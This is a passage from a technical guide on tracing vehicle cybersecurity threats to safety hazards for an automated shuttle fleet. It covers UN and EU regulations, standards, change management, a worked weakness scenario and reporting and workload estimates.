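The EU comes closer to requiring a link between threats and hazards, because the manufacturer's safety analysis must cover cybersecurity threats. In a recital, the European Commission says that authorities need criteria for assessing whether the safety concept addresses the relevant hazards and risks. An assessor therefore has good reason to ask which hazard a threat leads to. The manufacturer has to answer, but it doesn't have to keep a record that would let anyone check the answer.

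How demanding assessors are will depend partly on guidance. The European Commission published an interpretation of the regulation in early 2024 and an addendum on safety management and remote management a year later. A second addendum (European Commission, 2025) describes putting the regulation's new elements into practice as a task for both industry and the national authorities.

### Draft UN Regulation No 185

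In June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations, adopted a regulation on automated driving systems that is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of it on 30 July 2026 as draft Regulation No 185. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months, by the end of January 2027. It would then enter into force the same day, except in countries that had objected or said they would not apply it from that date.

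The text consists of document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137 and a set of late changes. Most of these changes concern numbering and brackets, but GlobalAutoRegs (2026) also lists changes to fallback requirements and data recording, so a company that works from the spring draft may have the wrong requirements.

According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed pass/fail tests. In a study for Britain's Department for Transport, HORIBA MIRA (2023) similarly recommended a safety case report over prescriptive rules for low-speed automated vehicles like the shuttle, because the technology was changing quickly and no standard method of assurance existed.

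A matching regulation, Global Technical Regulation No 26, serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to comments on its draft from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, the safety case must contain a description of the system, a safety concept, and an argument made up of claims, reasoning and evidence. Someone independent must review it, but the Alliance complains that the draft doesn't specify the reviewer's qualifications or whether the reviewer must come from outside the company.

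None of these descriptions mentions a link between threats and hazards, so an applicant should confirm with the authority, using the adopted text, whether one is required. An authority could insist on one. According to Consumer Reports (2026), the draft global regulation requires an automated driving system to be "free from unreasonable safety risks", and a safety case that ignores attacks can hardly support that claim.

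It is less certain whether anyone would check. According to a UK paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), some requirements in Regulation No 185 have no instructions for assessing them, and some assessment instructions have no matching requirement. A guidance document that WP.29 may adopt in March 2027 should help with interpretation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). It cannot fill a gap in the regulation because it adds no new obligations.

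A second phase of work starts in The Hague on 7 December 2026, with proposals due by January 2029. Two of the subjects GlobalAutoRegs lists would affect the shuttle directly: what a vehicle should do when expected remote support does not arrive, and how to treat a collision to which the vehicle's choice of stopping place may have contributed. The shuttle's teams met both problems when they considered an interrupted remote link.

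#### The United States

NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country in the global agreement is expected to start adopting all or part of a new regulation into its own law, or to explain in writing why it cannot. The hardest question for the US is who would check a safety case. Consumer Reports wants independent assessment because otherwise the manufacturer alone decides whether its vehicle is safe enough. The Alliance replies that NHTSA has neither the legal power nor the technical capacity to approve safety cases before vehicles go on the road, and that no country can yet assess them in the depth expected in the draft.

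Both have a point, but the Alliance's second objection is more worrying for security, because an authority that struggles to assess an ordinary safety case is unlikely to trace a threat from one team's file to another's.

NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. The possible chapters include the safety case, remote assistance and monitoring after deployment, but none is devoted to cybersecurity.

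### Standards and aviation rules

Standards are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes them binding. UNECE mentions ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 in a footnote, as examples of what an authority's staff should know about risk assessment.

| Standard | Edition | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | Functional safety of road vehicles |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | 2021 | Cybersecurity of road vehicles |
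| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Safety cases for autonomous products |
| ISO/TS 5083 | May 2025 | Design, verification and validation of automated driving systems |

The first two are the editions the Alliance cited in February 2026. The last is current according to BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025). The Alliance wants regulators to accept compliance with such standards as meeting the matching parts of the new safety management requirements. That would save work, but separate certificates from two departments would again show only that both processes exist.

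In aviation practice, security engineers link threats to hazards by starting from failure conditions that safety engineers have already classified. The law is more general. The EU's certification specifications for large aeroplanes call for protection against deliberate electronic interference that could affect safety. In August 2024, the FAA proposed a similar rule for the United States to replace the special conditions it had been attaching to individual designs.

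The EU also has information security rules for aviation organisations. A recital published by EASA lets an authority accept compliance with other cybersecurity laws instead, if their requirements are at least equivalent in effect. An authority that does this should check that the other law covers effects on flight safety, since general cybersecurity laws may focus more on keeping services running.

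The UK government's *Cyber Security for Airworthiness and Air Safety*, one of the plainer rules, requires the senior people responsible for military flying to ensure that cyber threats to air safety are identified and suitably mitigated. It covers weaknesses introduced by accident as well as deliberately. The rule at least puts the threat and the harm in one sentence and makes particular people answerable for both.

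### Events that reopen a link

An authority approves the vehicle as it is at the time, and the interface record starts to go out of date soon afterwards. UNECE requires manufacturers to keep the risk assessment current and to monitor vehicles on the road for attacks and weaknesses. It leaves the procedure to them. For the shuttle, four kinds of event should reopen an entry:

| Event | Entries to reopen | What to ask |
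|---|---|---|
| A software or map update | Those that name a changed component, monitor or message | Does the evidence still apply to the new version? |
| A newly found weakness | Those that name the affected component or anything that shares it | Which hazards could someone now cause more easily? |
| An incident or near miss | Those for the hazard, and for any monitor that should have reacted | Did the vehicle do what the entry predicts? |
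| A changed route or service | Those whose assumptions mention the road, the traffic or the staff | Would the same attack now do more harm? |

Updates are the most frequent reason to revise the links. Under Regulation No 155, the manufacturer must notify the authority of any change that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity or the approval documents, and the authority decides whether a new assessment is needed. The Alliance warns that heavy documentation can freeze designs and slow improvements. Good links reduce that burden. For example, if an update changes only the route display for passengers, and the record shows that the display shares nothing with the brakes, nobody needs to reopen the argument about braking.

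A changed route is easy to miss because the vehicle stays the same. Suppose the city extends the shuttle's loop across a railway line. The extension changes no software, so the company may have nothing to report under Regulation No 155, but a false obstacle on the crossing could now stop a shuttle in front of a train. The Alliance says the draft global regulation is unclear about how to manage changes to the conditions in which a vehicle may operate, and asks that small changes not require full recertification. That is reasonable if someone checks the assumptions first, because even a few hundred metres of new road can greatly affect H2.

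Incidents include honest mistakes and problems at other companies. If a tired assistant approves a pass at the wrong moment and the shuttle edges out, detects a lorry and stops, the company learns something about how its defence would handle a false approval.

### Who decides, and how fast

The two owners of an entry decide whether the link still holds. They can take days to settle a disagreement, so restricting the service needs a different rule. For the shuttle, either owner or the duty manager can restrict operation alone, but both owners must agree to lift the restriction. Restricting is made easier than resuming because a mistaken decision to keep running could kill someone, while a mistaken restriction loses fares and annoys passengers.

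If one company makes the shuttles and another runs them, they must agree in advance who can stop the fleet. TRL's *Safety Monitoring Framework* proposes that the manufacturer write an operational manual describing the monitoring each vehicle needs, and that the operator use the manual to set out its own duties in a deployment safety case. It would also help if the manual included a telephone number for someone who can answer security questions at night.

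UNECE requires manufacturers to deal with threats and weaknesses "within a reasonable timeframe" and gives no number of days. The shuttle company sets its own limits:

| What the weakness could do | Decide whether to restrict within | Finish the repair within |
|---|---|---|
| Cause a fatal hazard, with no tested defence left | 4 hours | No limit, but the restriction stays until then |
| Cause a fatal hazard, with a tested defence left | 2 days | 30 days |
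| Cause only minor harm | 1 week | 90 days |
| Cause no hazard | No decision needed | The next routine update |

The figures are invented, but the four-hour limit can be checked against the earlier calculation. The main channel fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours. In four hours of daytime service, 1,000 shuttles drive 4,000 hours, so if someone had already disabled every monitor, the company could expect 0.4 hazardous events before it decided. In two days the fleet drives about 22,000 hours, and the expected number rises to 2.2. Four hours is still uncomfortably long, but a shorter limit would leave little time to find out whether the weakness affects the shuttle at all.

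The company must restrict operation when the safety case no longer contains a sound argument that a potentially fatal hazard is controlled, even if there is no evidence that an attack is under way. For example, if the only remaining argument was that an attack would be very difficult, that argument fails once someone publishes an easy way to do it.

The company can restrict the service without stopping it, by switching off one function, avoiding one junction, lowering the speed or putting an attendant on board. If it has to withdraw the fleet, the shuttles should finish their trips and return to their depots, because ordering them all to stop where they are would cause H4, the immobilised fleet.

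### One weakness in the shuttle's records

There is still no evidence for Claim 1.1.2.4, that no weakness in the shared supplier's operating systems can disable both computers. Suppose the company put 1,000 shuttles on the road, arguing that such a weakness would be very hard to exploit.

The supplier announces a weakness that lets someone who has reached the shuttle's internal network freeze any computer running the operating system. The update engineer checks the list of installed software and finds the affected version on both computers. The engineer then searches the interface record for the supplier's name, finds claim 1.1.2.4 and the entries for H1 and H4, and marks them all as out of date.

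The engineer lowers the attack's scores for time and knowledge because the weakness is now public. The total falls from 26 points to 10, and the risk value rises from 2 to 5.

The braking engineer then finds out what the shuttle would do if an attack froze a computer. Nobody has to reproduce the attack, because switching the computer off on the test track has much the same effect.

| What freezes | What the shuttle does | Hazard |
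|---|---|---|
| The main computer | Brakes hard at once | H2 |
| The main computer on every shuttle | Brakes, then cannot drive until staff restart it | H2, then H4 |
| The monitor | Drives on as if nothing had happened | H1, when the main software next misses a person |

The third row is the most serious, although it looks the most harmless. The danger to pedestrians comes from an attacker freezing only the monitor, which staff might not notice until the next daily test. Claim 1.1.2.4 was about losing both computers, but freezing both would make the shuttle stop. The search had also missed H2, because nobody had linked the operating system to a sudden stop.

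The owners disagree about what to do. The update engineer argues that an attacker would still have to get onto the internal network. The braking engineer asks for a test showing that this is difficult, but there isn't one. After four hours, the duty manager restricts the service. The company has 100 trained attendants, so 100 shuttles keep running, each with someone aboard who can press a stop button wired to the brakes. The other 900 finish their trips and stay in the depots.

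On Thursday the company has a temporary remedy, new main software that makes the shuttle pull over if the monitor stops sending signals. This deals with the third row, but it also gives an attacker another way to stop a shuttle, so the teams add that threat to H2. They accept the threat for a few weeks because they confirm on the track that the shuttle clears junctions first and stops gradually. H4 remains, so the company sends out only 300 shuttles, the number its recovery crews could clear from the streets in an hour.

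The supplier's repair arrives after two weeks. The company tells the authority, tries the repair on three shuttles, tests the combinations of old and new software that could occur on the road, and then updates the rest. Both owners sign the entries for H1, H2 and H4 with the new version number, and the restriction ends.

They leave claim 1.1.2.4 open because, although the repair removed one weakness, both computers still depend on the same supplier. The company decides to move the monitor to a different operating system. This would have cost less before 900 shuttles spent three days in their depots.

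Records this frank carry a legal risk in the United States. The Alliance warns that safety documents could become evidence in lawsuits, and it wants protection against courts treating internal safety analyses as admissions. A lawyer could, for example, use an entry that stayed open for two weeks. But if a company keeps its record vague to avoid this risk, the record becomes useless to its own engineers.

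### What the company must report

Regulation No 155 requires the manufacturer to report the results of its monitoring, including new attacks, at least once a year and to confirm that its defences still work. If the report is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the cybersecurity certificate.

The new UN rules add safety reporting. Consumer Reports describes three levels in the draft global regulation: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on broader trends. Consumer Reports also wants reports to state whether the vehicle had used remote assistance or begun a minimal risk manoeuvre. For the shuttle, this information could reveal an attack, for instance if the shuttle repeatedly lost its link and stopped at the same junction. The Alliance objects that the thresholds would make trivial events reportable, such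 as a vehicle needing a tow because of a damaged sensor.

The question of which cybersecurity problems count was still under discussion in 2026. The draft guidance gave "Safety-relevant ECU compromised" as an example (an ECU is one of the vehicle's computers). A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would replace this with any identified cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant ECU. It would also delete a second example, "ADS control channel manipulated", and align reporting with Regulation No 155 where that regulation applies. A meeting in July accepted many changes to the guidance, but the meeting's published summary does not show whether this proposal was among them.

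For the shuttle, the change would improve reporting of one threat but might weaken reporting of another. Nobody had exploited the operating system weakness, so the old wording would not have required the company to report it. Under the new wording, the company would have reported it on the Monday, and the authority could have warned other manufacturers with the same supplier. But the false approval is a false message on a control channel, which the deleted example covered, and it compromises no computer. Unless the authority interprets "threat to a safety-relevant computer" broadly, that attack might go unreported. Keeping both examples would avoid the problem.

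The broader wording could also overwhelm authorities with reports, since every software weakness in a braking computer is arguably a threat to it. It would be sensible to use trace links as a filter and report only threats that lead to a hazard that could seriously injure someone.

Authorities are also interested in warning signs before a crash. The European Commission presented research in October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, that tested such signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This measure is promising for ordinary safety, but it would not have helped with the frozen monitor, because a shuttle without a monitor keeps the same distance until the main software fails.

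Much of this monitoring does not exist yet. *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Connected Automated Driving, April 2026) described the safety assessment of automated vehicles in use as still conceptual. For now, the company's own record has to be the main source of information.

### The workload

The operating system weakness took two engineers about three weeks. Most weaknesses take far less time, but there are many of them. Suppose the shuttle's suppliers announce 40 a month. Without links, both teams have to consider every one. If that takes two engineers one day each, the total is 80 working days a month, or the full-time work of four people.

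With links, one engineer can check in half an hour whether the component affected by a weakness appears in the interface record. Checking 40 weaknesses a month takes 20 hours, or two and a half days. If one in ten affects a component in the record, those four need a full assessment at two days each, which adds eight days and brings the total to ten and a half days a month.

If the number of announcements doubles, as it could when AI tools search the same software for flaws, the totals become 160 days and 21 days. Twenty-one days is about one full-time job, which a small company can just about manage. The saving depends on the record correctly showing which components matter. H2 was missing from the search results for the operating system. If the entries for H1 and H4 had also been missing, the engineer would have closed the announcement in half an hour.

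The company will still fall behind on reading announcements in some months. When it does, it should start with the components that the monitor and the main computer share, and mark every entry that has an unread announcement. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the owners of an "agreed" entry checked it last week or months ago.
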